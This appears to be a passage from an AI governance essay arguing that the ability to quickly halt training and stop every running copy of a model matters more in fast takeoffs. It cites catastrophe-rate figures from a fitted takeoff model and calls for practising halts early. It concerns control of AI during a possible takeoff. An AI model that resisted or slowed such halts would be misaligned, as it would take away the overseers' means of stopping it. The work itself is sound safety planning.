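The ability to halt training and stop running models is useful at any takeoff speed, but how quickly people can use it matters more as AI improves. In Gan's fitted model of an 18-month takeoff, the rate of catastrophe rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month. At the final rate, the chance that a catastrophe happens before a halt is complete is 45% if the halt takes two weeks and about 4% if it takes one day. At the starting rate, the chance is about 0.2% even if the halt takes two weeks.

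Developers and governments could practise halts while the stakes are low to find out how long it takes to reach the right people and confirm that every copy has stopped. They would also need to settle who can order a halt and what evidence would justify ending it. *AI 2040* relies on officials doing much of this late. *Introducing Plan A* says that in this scenario the world is already heading for an intelligence explosion when the American government realises that it can't control the situation while the race continues. The government then builds a joint regulatory system with China. Starting this late could work if takeoff lasts years, but not if it lasts weeks.
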